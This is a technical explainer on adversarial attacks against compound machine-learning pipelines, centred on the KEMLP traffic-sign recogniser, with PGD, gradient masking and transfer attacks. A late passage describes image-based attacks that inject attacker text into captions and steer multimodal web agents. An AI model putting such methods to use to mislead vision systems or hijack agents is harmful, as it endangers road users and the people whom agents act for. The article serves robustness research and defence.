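# Attacking a compound machine-learning pipeline: white-box sensor, black-box sensor and pipeline distillation attacks

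## Adversarial examples and why a compound pipeline blocks the usual attack

A compound machine-learning pipeline computes its answer from the outputs of several models, processing steps or rules. For example, a road-sign recogniser may combine a neural network that identifies the sign with smaller models that check its shape, and a malware scanner may search a file for known byte patterns before any learned model examines it. Attackers can fool a single neural network with a well-understood method that follows the network's derivatives, but this method breaks down on many compound pipelines because some of their parts have no useful derivative. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem when they tested their own road-sign recogniser in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, and they introduced three alternatives: the white-box sensor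 attack, the black-box sensor attack and the black-box pipeline attack.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give the usual formal version. Take a natural input x and some measure D of the difference between two inputs. An altered input x′ is adversarial if

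D(x, x′) ≤ ε, and the system misclassifies x′.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. For images, D is most often the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets the attacker make every pixel up to 8 levels lighter or darker, about 3% of the range. Gürel and colleagues tested budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32. A person can usually see a change of 32, which is an eighth of the range.

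The budget assumes that a small change does not alter the input's true class. This assumption is more convenient than realistic. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put stickers on it, which change a few pixels by a lot. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel-budget setting is "highly limited", but defend it as a minimum test because a system that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, though passing does not guarantee that it will withstand them. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, because the attacker can add a great deal to a file as long as the program still runs and does its damage.

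### Projected gradient descent

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, far too many for blind trial and error, but an attacker can use a neural network's gradient instead. The network's loss L measures how badly its prediction fits the true label y, and it is a differentiable function of the pixel values. The gradient ∇L therefore shows whether slightly increasing each value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it.

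The standard way to do this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update many times:

x(t+1) = Proj[x(t) + η · sign(∇L)]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps and η is the step size. The sign function throws away the size of each gradient entry and keeps only +1, −1 or 0. Proj moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

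Suppose a pixel had the value 120 in the original image, with ε = 4 and η = 1, so it can range from 116 to 124. After a few steps it is at 123 and the gradient is +0.02. The sign is +1, so the pixel moves to 124. If the next gradient is also positive, the step takes it to 125 and Proj brings it back to 124. A gradient of −0.02 at 123 would have moved it to 122. A gradient of exactly zero would have left it at 123. This doesn't matter for one pixel, but if the gradient is zero at every pixel, the image stops changing and the attack fails.

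The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for the many-step version, PGD. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not do much better than PGD. Much of researchers' trust in PGD as a test rests on results like these, which all come from single networks with informative gradients.

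Gürel and colleagues used 1,000 steps per image with a step size of 1/255. This step size makes sense only as a fraction of the full brightness range, which makes each step one brightness level. On the 0–255 scale, 1,000 such steps would move a pixel by less than 4 levels, too little to use up a budget of 32.

### Where the gradient stops

A compound pipeline has the form

F(x) = R(s∗(x), s₁(x), …, sₖ(x)).

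Each s is a sensor, which in the appendix by Gürel and colleagues means a model that reads the input and outputs a prediction, not a physical device such as a camera. The main model s∗ performs the pipeline's task by itself. The auxiliary models s₁ to sₖ predict related facts, such as whether a sign is octagonal. The reasoning component R uses weighted rules to combine all these outputs into one answer.

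To run PGD on the whole system, an end-to-end attack, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss on the final answer. The chain rule gives it as a sum with one term for each route from the pixels to the answer:

∇L = ∂L/∂R · [∂R/∂s∗ · ∂s∗/∂x + ∂R/∂s₁ · ∂s₁/∂x + … + ∂R/∂sₖ · ∂sₖ/∂x]

A sensor can itself be a chain of functions, such as sᵢ(x) = h(c(g(x))), where g prepares the image, c is a small neural network that outputs a probability, and h turns the probability into yes or no. Its derivative is the product h′ · c′ · g′, which is zero if any factor is zero.

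That zero comes from the yes/no step. Suppose h outputs "yes" above a probability of 0.5, and the network puts the probability of an octagon at 0.73. The attacker changes a pixel slightly and the probability falls to 0.72. The output is still "yes", so h′ = 0. The same is true at every probability except 0.5, where the output jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. The attacker needs the information in c′ about which pixels make the sign look less octagonal, but multiplying by zero discards it.

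Other common parts cause the same trouble in their own ways:

- Segmentation separates the sign from its background by keeping some pixels and dropping others. Some gradient does get through the kept pixels, but it holds no information about how a change to the image would alter the selection, and a bad selection may do more harm than any change to the pixels inside it.
- An edge extractor that returns a black-and-white outline applies a cut-off to differences in brightness.
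- A decision tree compares a feature with a cut-off and branches left or right, so its output is flat between cut-offs. (The "gradient" in "gradient-boosted trees" refers to how engineers train them and gives an attacker nothing to follow.)
- A signature match finds a byte pattern in a file or does not.

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a scanner that has several of these at once. It checks files against signatures first, then uses boosted decision trees, then a transformer (a type of neural network), with confidence thresholds that decide which files go on to the next stage. Only the transformer has ordinary gradients. It reads a report of what the program did inside an emulator, so its gradients lead back to that report and not to the file's bytes, which are what the attacker can change.

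Engineers who want to improve such systems face the same problem. According to the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), gradient-based training works for a single network but not for systems with non-differentiable components, which need other methods.

In the road-sign recogniser, even the path through the main model blocks the gradient at its last step. Gürel and colleagues define s∗ as a label, not a probability, and the rule attached to it only checks whether that label equals the candidate answer. If an attacker runs PGD on F, the software will either fail to compute a gradient or return zero for every pixel. In the second case, sign(0) = 0, so PGD leaves the image unchanged.

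A careless tester could record this as robustness. Apparent robustness that comes from useless gradients rather than correct decisions is usually called gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues warn that masked gradients can make an optimisation-based attack fail even though all the adversarial examples it was looking for still exist. In the octagon detector, any change that takes the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 still flips the answer, but the attacker can't use the flat derivative to find such a change. The attacker can, for instance, substitute an approximate gradient or, as Gürel and colleagues did, take gradients from a different model.

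### What the attacker wants, can change and knows

Any claim that a system is robust needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because without it, either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any experiment could.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit. Malware authors care only about errors that label malicious software as harmless. An attacker's capability includes the budget ε and whether they can submit inputs to the running system and read its answers.

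NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the learned parameters, or have data similar to the training data.

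The attacker's level of access makes a large difference to the measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, to resist attack. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attackers, who had its gradients, and 64% against attackers who worked from other models. A model that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box attacker with the same goal and budget, but the reverse does not hold. This is why Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

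Compound pipelines fit these levels awkwardly, since an attacker may know one part completely and the rest not at all. The three attacks of Gürel and colleagues differ in where the gradients come from:

- In a white-box sensor attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples with the main model's own gradients and then gives them to the whole pipeline.
- In a black-box sensor attack, the attacker trains a substitute for the main model, with the same architecture and the same training data, and makes the adversarial examples on that.
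- In a black-box pipeline attack, the attacker trains the substitute on the original training images but with labels that the whole pipeline produced, and makes the adversarial examples on that.

Each of these attacks relies on transfer rather than on computing a gradient of F. Transfer means that an adversarial example made on one system also succeeds against another.

In NIST's terms, both "black-box" attacks are grey-box, because the attacker has the original training images and knows the main model's architecture. Gürel and colleagues use the term more loosely, as do Mądry and colleagues, who count an attacker with the training set and a rough idea of the architecture as black-box. "White-box" describes access to the main model only, and the attacker does not use the auxiliary models or the rules. Relative to the whole pipeline, all three attacks therefore fall between full knowledge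 and none, although a reader might take the robustness that Gürel and colleagues report "under both whitebox and blackbox settings" to mean that they tested both extremes.

### Two meanings of "distillation"

Distillation means training one model to reproduce another system's outputs. In the black-box pipeline attack, the attacker uses the copy's gradients to create adversarial examples and then no longer needs the copy.

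In 2026 the phrase "distillation attack" became familiar in a different sense, meaning the copying of a commercial language model through its answers. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. Fortune (2026) covered the accusation. In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar charges against six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory, but accepted that distillation itself is a legitimate research technique. The press adopted the US AI companies' phrase, as in the headline of Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

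In those cases the attacker wants the copy itself and doesn't need to make the original model misclassify anything. NIST's taxonomy classes evasion, which includes adversarial examples, as a violation of a system's integrity, and the extraction of information about a model as a breach of privacy. The word "distillation" also appears in the name of a defence against adversarial examples, "defensive distillation", which a later attack overcame.

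## The road-sign recogniser on which the three attacks were defined

The road-sign recogniser is called the Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP). Gürel and colleagues built it as a defence and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021. Stop signs are octagonal, so if a neural network mistakes a speed-limit sign for a stop sign, a system that also has an octagon detector and a rule linking the two can detect the conflict and correct the answer. Whether this works under attack depends on how heavily the pipeline relies on each model, and on whether one disturbance can mislead several models at once.

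### Twelve signs and nineteen models

The images come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which covers 43 types of sign. Gürel and colleagues kept only 12 types, because more would have needed many more detectors and rules. They picked common signs that look different from one another. The resulting dataset has 14,880 training images, 972 validation images and 3,888 test images, all cropped and resized to 32 by 32 pixels. For an experiment with stickers on stop signs, they replaced the German stop signs with American ones.

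Six of the 12 signs have a border that no other sign in the set has: stop, priority road, construction area, yield, do not enter, and end of previous limitation. The other six share two border types. "No vehicles" and the speed limits of 20, 50 and 120 all have a red ring, while "keep right" and "turn left ahead" are both blue discs, so only the contents tell these signs apart. The pipeline uses 19 models to check all this:

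| Models | Number | What they read | What they detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 1 | the whole image | which of the 12 signs it is |
| Preventative border networks | 8 | border pixels | each of the 8 border types |
| Permissive border networks | 6 | border pixels | the 6 borders that belong to one sign only |
| Permissive content networks | 3 | outline of the sign's content | blank circle, arrow right and down, arrow left |
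| Permissive digit network | 1 | outline of the sign's content | 20, 50 or 120 |

All 18 auxiliary models are neural networks, and 17 of them have the same backbone architecture as the main network, a convolutional network called GTSRB-CNN. The other is the digit network, whose design comes from work on recognising numbers in street photographs. The auxiliary models therefore differ from the main network mostly in their inputs and in what they detect.

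### One stop sign on its way through the pipeline

Given a photograph of a stop sign, the main network reads all of its pixels and outputs one of the 12 labels. Separately, the pipeline runs GrabCut, a segmentation method from 2004 that uses no neural network. GrabCut starts from a rough box around an object and estimates which colours are typical of the object and which of the background. It then assigns every pixel to one or the other, looking for the assignment with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is higher when a pixel's colour fits its side badly, and when two neighbouring pixels of similar colour end up on different sides. GrabCut then re-estimates the colours from the new assignment and repeats the process.

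The pipeline uses the mask to make two reduced images. One keeps only the border pixels, here the octagonal rim, and goes to all 14 border networks. The other keeps only the content, here the word STOP. An edge operator turns this content into an outline for the content and digit networks. If everything works, the two octagon networks output "yes" and all the others output "no". No network detects the word STOP, so the auxiliary models' only positive evidence for a stop sign comes from its border.

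### Permissive and preventative rules

In a permissive rule, an auxiliary fact implies the sign. For example, if the border is an octagon, this is a stop sign. A preventative rule runs the other way, so if this is a stop sign, the border is an octagon. Each of the 12 signs has one rule of each kind. For the speed limit of 50, the preventative rule requires a red ring, but the permissive rule uses the digits because three other signs also have a red ring.

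Some of the permissive rules hold only for this small set of signs. An upright red triangle implies "construction area" here because Gürel and colleagues left out the many other warning signs with the same border. A recogniser for all 43 types would need finer detectors.

The octagon has two networks because a false "yes" wrongly triggers the permissive rule, while a false "no" wrongly triggers the preventative one. Gürel and colleagues therefore trained the permissive networks with a much heavier penalty for a false "yes", and the preventative networks with a much heavier one for a false "no". On an unclear image, the permissive network will tend to output "no" and the preventative network "yes".

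To combine the outputs, the pipeline gives every sensor a weight. In the two-class version of the formula, the answer o is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for anything else:

P(o) = (1/Z) · exp( bₒ + w∗·[o = s∗] + Σ wᵢ·[sᵢ ⇒ o] + Σ wⱼ·[o ⇒ sⱼ] )

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The index i runs over the permissive models and j over the preventative ones, bₒ is a constant for each answer, and Z makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The model is log-linear, meaning the logarithm of the probability is a weighted sum plus a constant. An answer that breaks a rule with a positive weight becomes less probable but not impossible. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a successor to KEMLP, uses the general name for models of this kind, Markov logic networks.

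An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so most of the terms cancel when one compares o = 1 with o = 0. The remaining difference is a single score:

score = b + w∗(2s∗ − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

P(stop sign) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here b is b₁ − b₀. The main model always affects the score, adding w∗ if it outputs "stop" and subtracting w∗ if it doesn't. A permissive model adds its weight when it outputs "yes" and has no effect when it outputs "no". A preventative model subtracts its weight when it outputs "no" and otherwise has no effect. The biased training therefore pushes each auxiliary network, in uncertain cases, towards the output that leaves the score unchanged. With 12 signs, the pipeline computes a probability for each label and chooses the most probable one.

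### Where the gradient breaks

Rounding each network's output to a label or a yes/no blocks the gradient, as do GrabCut and the edge operator. The neural networks and the weighted rules don't block it. If the sensors passed on probabilities instead of hard outputs, the derivative of the score would be 2w∗ with respect to the main model's output and wᵢ or wⱼ with respect to an auxiliary model's.

An attacker who has a network can easily get around the rounding by reading the network's probability before that step, and later pipelines of this family pass on probabilities anyway. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an attacker has altered a speed-limit sign so that the main model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a stop sign, while the octagon detector correctly assigns a probability of 0 to an octagon. If the rule "stop sign implies octagon" has weight w, the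 corrected probability of a stop sign is 0.9 / (0.1eʷ + 0.9), which is 0.55 for w = 2 and 0.31 for w = 3. The corrected probability changes smoothly with the sensors' probabilities, so a gradient can pass through the rules.

GrabCut is harder to handle. A border network's gradient is computed with the mask held fixed, but a tiny change to one pixel can occasionally change the mask across a whole patch of pixels. The image reaches the main network without passing through GrabCut or the edge operator, so the main network's gradients are by far the easiest to obtain.

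### Which sensors an attacker has to fool

An example with invented weights shows how the rules protect the answer. Let b = 0, w∗ = 1, the permissive octagon network's weight be 1.5 and the preventative one's be 2, and let the image show a stop sign. If all three sensors are right, the score is 1 + 1.5 − 0 = 2.5 and the probability of "stop" is 0.92. If the attacker fools only the main model, its term becomes −1, which lowers the score to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, so the answer is still "stop". If the permissive network fails as well, its term drops from 1.5 to 0, the score falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27.

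The table adds the remaining combinations of one or two errors and repeats the calculation with w∗ = 3:

| Sensors in error | Score, w∗ = 1 | P(stop) | Score, w∗ = 3 | P(stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 0.92 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| main | 0.5 | 0.62 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| permissive | 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.95 |
| preventative | 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| main and permissive | −1 | 0.27 | −3 | 0.05 |
| main and preventative | −1.5 | 0.18 | −3.5 | 0.03 |
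| permissive and preventative | −1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 |

With w∗ = 1, no single error changes the answer, but any two do. The attacker can therefore succeed without fooling the main model: if both octagon networks fail, the pipeline rejects a stop sign that the main model has recognised. With w∗ = 3, the pipeline's answer is the main model's answer in every row, and the auxiliary models only raise or lower its certainty.

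The preventative rule matters more when the attacker wants the opposite mistake. Suppose the image shows a speed-limit sign and the attacker has made the main model output "stop". Both octagon networks correctly output "no", so the permissive one adds nothing and the preventative one subtracts 2. With w∗ = 1, the score is 1 − 2 = −1 and the pipeline rejects the false stop sign, but with w∗ = 3, the score is 3 − 2 = 1 and the pipeline accepts the sign.

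Zhang and colleagues argue that rules make an attack harder because the attacker has to fool additional sensors in a way that fits the logical relations between them. The example supports this only if the main model's weight is less than the combined weight of the auxiliary models that can count against it.

### Learning the weights from flipped outputs

Gürel and colleagues fit the weights by maximum likelihood, using gradient descent to maximise the probability that the pipeline gives to the true labels of the training images. If the training images are all clean, the main network gets a dominant weight, as in the case of w∗ = 3, because it labels 99.38% of clean test images correctly. The rules then have practically no effect on the pipeline's output.

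They get round this by adding artificial adversarial cases, in which they randomly flip the main model's output before fitting the weights. The share of such cases is the adversarial ratio. Creating these cases doesn't require running an attack, because only the main model's output label changes. The pipeline can predict them correctly only if the fitting process gives the auxiliary models some weight.

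The theory in their appendix gives an estimate of the size of the effect. In the two-class version, if the main model's output is right in a fraction p of the training cases and wrong equally often on both classes, its best weight is log(p/(1 − p)). If the main model is perfect on clean images, this weight is infinite when no outputs are flipped. Flipping 5% of the outputs lowers it to 2.9 and flipping 27% lowers it to 1.0, so the two halves of the table above correspond roughly to these two ratios. At 50% the weight is zero, because the output carries no information.

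The two-class formula would give a negative weight above 50%, but with 12 labels the weight need not be negative. At a ratio of 0.8, the main model's output is still correct in about 20% of cases. If the flips are spread evenly over the 11 wrong labels, each wrong label appears in only about 7% of cases, so the output is still some evidence for the label it names.

Gürel and colleagues tried ratios from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the best results. They used 0.8 for the white-box sensor attack, 0.2 for both black-box attacks and 0.4 for the stickers. Choosing the ratio separately for each attack favours the defence, since a real defender has to fix the weights before knowing which attack will come. They also ran a fairer test, with the ratio fixed at 0.5 against all 46 attacks and corruptions, and report that the pipeline still clearly improved on the main model. They report the same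 clean accuracy for the pipeline, 98.28%, at ratios of 0.2 and 0.8. Either the different weights hardly affected the answers on clean images, or they measured clean accuracy once and reported it for both ratios.

The flipped cases also represent an attack that misleads the main model but leaves every other sensor as accurate as before. A real adversarial image also passes through GrabCut and the border networks. If these make more mistakes on adversarial images than on clean ones, the learned weights rely on them too much.

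### The independence assumption

Gürel and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the pipeline is more accurate than its main model on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The proof assumes that the sensors err independently once the true class y is known:

P(s∗, s₁, …, sₖ | y) = P(s∗ | y) · P(s₁ | y) · … · P(sₖ | y)

This has to hold separately for clean images and for attacked images. The sensors' outputs can agree because the input is the same stop sign, but one sensor's mistake on a stop sign must not make another sensor's mistake more likely.

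A simplified case shows how much the result gains from this. Suppose that the main model is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and that there are n permissive and n preventative models of equal quality. Let α be the probability that an auxiliary model correctly triggers its rule, and ε the probability that it does so wrongly. If the two classes are equally common and α is larger than ε, the pipeline's accuracy is at least

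1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With α − ε = 0.5, the bound is 95% for n = 6 and 99.8% for n = 12. Extra models help because their unrelated mistakes average out. They would add nothing if all models of the same kind, permissive or preventative, erred on the same images. The recogniser that Gürel and colleagues built has only one rule of each kind per sign, so n = 1 and the bound can't rise above 86%, even with perfect auxiliary models.

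The auxiliary models probably can't meet the assumption, because one segmentation step feeds them all. Suppose an attack spoils the mask on 10% of stop-sign images and both octagon networks err on those images, while each errs independently on 5% of the rest. Each network is then wrong on 14.5% of images. If their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 2.1% of images, but they are both wrong on 10.2%, almost five times as many. With the weights of the first example, the pipeline gives the wrong answer on those images even if the main model is right.

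The biased training may reduce this effect. If, given a ruined border image, the permissive octagon network outputs its preferred "no" and the preventative one its preferred "yes", neither changes the score and the pipeline returns the main model's output. A spoiled mask then does no harm by itself, but it removes the octagon networks' protection, so the attacker only has to fool the main model as well.

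The overlap varies by sign. For the six signs with a border of their own, the permissive and preventative networks receive the same pixels and have the same backbone architecture. For the other six, the permissive network receives the content and the preventative network receives the border, so a sticker on the digits could mislead one but not the other, although both still depend on GrabCut. The main model doesn't use the mask, but it shares its backbone with most of the auxiliary networks, which may help adversarial examples transfer between them.

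As evidence that the segmentation withstands attack, Gürel and colleagues show example images in which GrabCut and the edge operator still extract the border and content correctly. They don't report how often this fails, or how often two sensors err together. In these examples, the attacker was trying to fool a neural network and had no reason to disturb the mask.

Researchers in weak supervision, who train models on labels from many unreliable sources, have run into the same problem. According to *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019), such sources often have strongly correlated outputs because they share data or a labelling strategy. Accounting for these correlations raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 4.64 points over assuming independence. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) describes an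 experiment with sources that label at random but are correlated. Such sources can outvote the useful ones unless the method accounts for their correlation.

KEMLP has an advantage over those systems because Gürel and colleagues fit its weights to images with known labels. If two octagon networks make the same mistakes on the training images, the fitting process can divide the weight between them to avoid counting the same evidence twice. It can't do this for mistakes that coincide only under attack, because only the main model's output changes in the artificial adversarial cases.

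## White-box sensor attack: using the main model's gradients

The white-box sensor attack uses only the main network's gradients, which are the easiest to obtain. Gürel and colleagues took a test image with its true label, ran projected gradient descent on the main network's loss, and then gave the resulting image to the whole pipeline. They used GrabCut, the edge operator, the 18 auxiliary networks and the weighted rules only after the image was final.

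The attacker needs the main network's architecture and weights, but does not need to know that the pipeline contains any other model. The 1,000 steps are more than enough to fool the main network. At one brightness level per step, a pixel can reach the limit of a budget of 4 in four steps and a budget of 32 in 32 steps, and the remaining steps refine the pattern.

### What the optimisation ignores

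Much of that refinement has no effect on the pipeline, because the rules receive only the main network's label. Once the label has changed from "stop" to "speed limit 50", lowering the probability of "stop" from 0.4 to 0.001 raises the loss but doesn't change the rules' input. An attacker targeting the pipeline would do better to use the rest of the budget against the octagon networks.

The attack also ignores which wrong label the main network outputs, although that label strongly affects the result of the rules. The invented weights in the earlier example were 1 for the main network, 1.5 for a permissive network and 2 for a preventative one. With these weights, if the image shows a stop sign and the main network outputs "50", "stop" leads by 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5, because the octagon supports "stop" and the missing red ring counts against "50".

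Suppose the image shows a speed limit of 50 and the main network outputs "20". Both answers fit the red ring, so only the digit network contradicts the main network, and the correct answer leads by just 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. An attacker who knew the rules would look for such confusions. The white-box sensor attack finds them only by chance, because its loss depends on the true label's probability, not on which label replaces it.

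### How the pipeline can still fail

The main network could outweigh the auxiliary networks if its weight is large enough, and that weight depends on the adversarial ratio. Gürel and colleagues chose a ratio of 0.8 for this attack. Given the earlier shares of 20% for the true label and about 7% for each wrong one, the main network's best weight at that ratio is log(0.20/0.073), or about 1.0, if the networks err independently. At a ratio of 0.2 it would be about 3.8. The main network therefore had a fairly small weight in this test, and probably couldn't often outweigh several working auxiliary networks.

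The other danger is that the perturbation also disrupts auxiliary networks it wasn't aimed at. The border networks receive some of the same altered pixels, and their shared backbone may help the pattern mislead them too. The edge operator is vulnerable because two neighbouring pixels of equal brightness can end up 2ε apart, which is 8 levels at a budget of 4 and 64 levels, a quarter of the whole range, at a budget of 32. A difference that large could show up as an edge where the sign has none.

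An auxiliary network can do harm without giving false evidence. In the example with the two speed limits, if the digit network stops recognising the 50, its 1.5 disappears and "20" wins by 1. Most of the permissive networks are especially prone to this failure because they are biased towards "no".

### Results for the standard network

These are the 2021 results for a main network with ordinary training. The last column divides the pipeline's gain in accuracy by the main network's error rate:

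| Budget ε | Main network correct | Pipeline correct | Main network's errors corrected, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.38% | 98.28% | none |
| 4 | 67.31% | 85.39% | 55% |
| 8 | 43.13% | 71.76% | 50% |
| 16 | 13.50% | 48.89% | 41% |
| 32 | 3.63% | 26.13% | 23% |

Fooling the main network does not always fool the pipeline. At a budget of 8, the main network is wrong but the pipeline is right on at least 28.6% of the images.

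An attack doesn't strictly need to fool the main network to make the pipeline fail. Of 3,888 clean images, the main network gets about 24 wrong and the pipeline about 67, so the auxiliary networks and rules overturn a correct answer on at least 43. An attack could exploit this weakness by targeting the auxiliary networks, but this one doesn't target them.

The decline in the last column is the best available evidence of side-effect damage. Gürel and colleagues used the same adversarial ratio at every budget, so the influence of each network stayed the same. If the auxiliary networks had been as accurate on heavily perturbed images as on lightly perturbed ones, the pipeline should have corrected a roughly constant share of the main network's errors. Instead, the share fell from at least 55% at a budget of 4 to at most 27% at a budget of 32. (The 27% assumes that every correct answer the pipeline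 gave at that budget was a correction.)

Another possible reason is that larger budgets produced more of the confusions that the rules are bad at catching, such as those between 50 and 20. The published tables list results only for the main network and the pipeline, which isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Running each auxiliary network on the attacked images would distinguish them and take very little compute.

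The pipeline also compares well with adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on adversarial examples, but the comparison is biased in the pipeline's favour. A network trained this way with a budget of 8 scored 71.76% by itself against attacks of that size, the same as the pipeline with its ordinary main network, but only 93.72% on clean images. The attack on the adversarially trained network used that network's own gradients, while the attack on the pipeline targeted just one of its 19 models.

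### Fog, snow and other distortions

Gürel and colleagues also used the main network's gradients to shape distortions other than ordinary pixel noise: fog, snow, JPEG compression errors, striped "Gabor" textures and elastic warping. At the stronger of two JPEG settings, the main network scored 27.01% and the pipeline 63.40%. Under elastic warping, they scored 24.31% and 52.37%. The pipeline therefore corrected a net 50% of the main network's errors for JPEG and 37% for warping. The lower share for warping fits the pipeline's design, because warping bends the outlines that the border networks rely on, but the share was almost the same (38%) for the strong snow attack, which doesn't bend anything.

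A test with no attacker shows more clearly that the pipeline helps less when a disturbance affects every model. Under simulated fog, the main network scored 76.23% and the pipeline 78.14%, a gain of less than two points. When Gürel and colleagues altered the contrast instead, with the same adversarial ratio, the pipeline raised accuracy from 57.61% to 72.43%. The auxiliary networks evidently helped much less in fog, probably because it also obscured the borders and contents of the signs.

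### Stickers on 40 stop signs

In the sticker test, the main network recognised 2 of 40 stop signs (5%), while the pipeline recognised 35 (87.5%). Both recognised all 40 without stickers. Gürel and colleagues reused the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018, with the same colours and shapes, on the same 40 images and against the same classifier. They placed the stickers on the images digitally, so the test did not cover changes in viewing angle, distance or light.

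The gain is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. With 40 signs, sampling error alone makes any figure from about 74% to 95% plausible for the pipeline. The test is also narrow, because stickers inside the rim of a stop sign leave the octagon that the auxiliary networks rely on mostly intact. Eykholt and colleagues designed the stickers before the pipeline existed, so they had no reason to disrupt the border.

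A simpler defence did about as well here. In tests by Gürel and colleagues, a network trained on images with small adversarial patches recognised 36 of the 40 stickered signs by itself. But its protection was specialised. At a pixel budget of 8 it scored 28.76%, worse than the ordinary network. A version trained with slightly larger patches recognised 13 of the stickered signs.

### Other tests that attack one part and measure the whole

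Researchers often measure an attack's effect only on the component they target. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 of which had been tested on systems that combine several sensing devices. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still fail to affect a full driving system with tracking, planning and control.

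The closest parallel to the white-box sensor attack is an attack on software agents that use websites on a person's behalf. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can alter only one picture on a page, such as a seller's own product photo, by up to 16 brightness levels per pixel. A captioning model with known weights describes the pictures, and a language model, GPT-4o, chooses actions from the captions and a screenshot. The attack used projected gradient descent on the captioning model alone. It put the attacker's text into 92% of the captions, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of the tasks. With the older GPT-4V in place of GPT-4o, the agent did so in 67%.

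Wu and colleagues then added an evaluator, a further model that reviews the agent's attempt and can send it back with comments. Their results depended on who read the attacked captions:

| Captions the deciding model reads | Captions the evaluator reads | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| attacked | no evaluator | 31% |
| attacked | clean | 25% |
| attacked | attacked | 36% |
| clean | attacked | 8% |

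The last row is direct evidence that an attacker can succeed without changing the main model's input. The third row shows that a check can make a system less safe if the same attack reaches the check. The shared segmentation step in the road-sign recogniser creates a similar risk.

Fixed rules can also make an attack considerably more or less effective. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that three of the four car models they tested keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during every stretch of the approach. If it works 80% of the time in each of five independent stretches, it hides the sign on only 0.8⁵ = 33% of approaches. Three published attacks with white-box access to the detector had average success rates of 57%, 87% and 48% on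 single video frames, but Wang and colleagues calculated system-level rates of 7%, 45% and 5%.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. One such attack succeeded on single frames only about a third as often as its sign-hiding counterpart, but its calculated system-level success rate was 88%. The system-level rates are estimates from a formula applied to outdoor measurements of research detectors, not results from driving the cars.

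A system is much easier to attack when all its information passes through the attacked part. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models that describe images. They used gradients only from the vision encoder, the part that converts the image into numbers for the language model. The encoder holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters, depending on the model. With changes limited to about 13 brightness levels, 93% to 99.8% of the attacked images led to descriptions that no longer matched the originals, according to a separate language model that compared them. The language model being attacked receives the image only through the encoder, so it has no other input with which to correct the encoder's errors. Making a model describe a particular unrelated image was much harder, with success rates of 2% to 41% under the same limit.

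A second source of information doesn't help much if the system gives it little influence. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five systems that combine a camera with radar in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026). They disturbed one device at a time, using blur, lens distortion and altered radar points instead of gradients. Moderate camera disturbances severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates even though the radar data were intact, while radar disturbances had smaller effects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to the systems' heavy reliance on camera features. The camera's position is much like that of a main network with a dominant weight.

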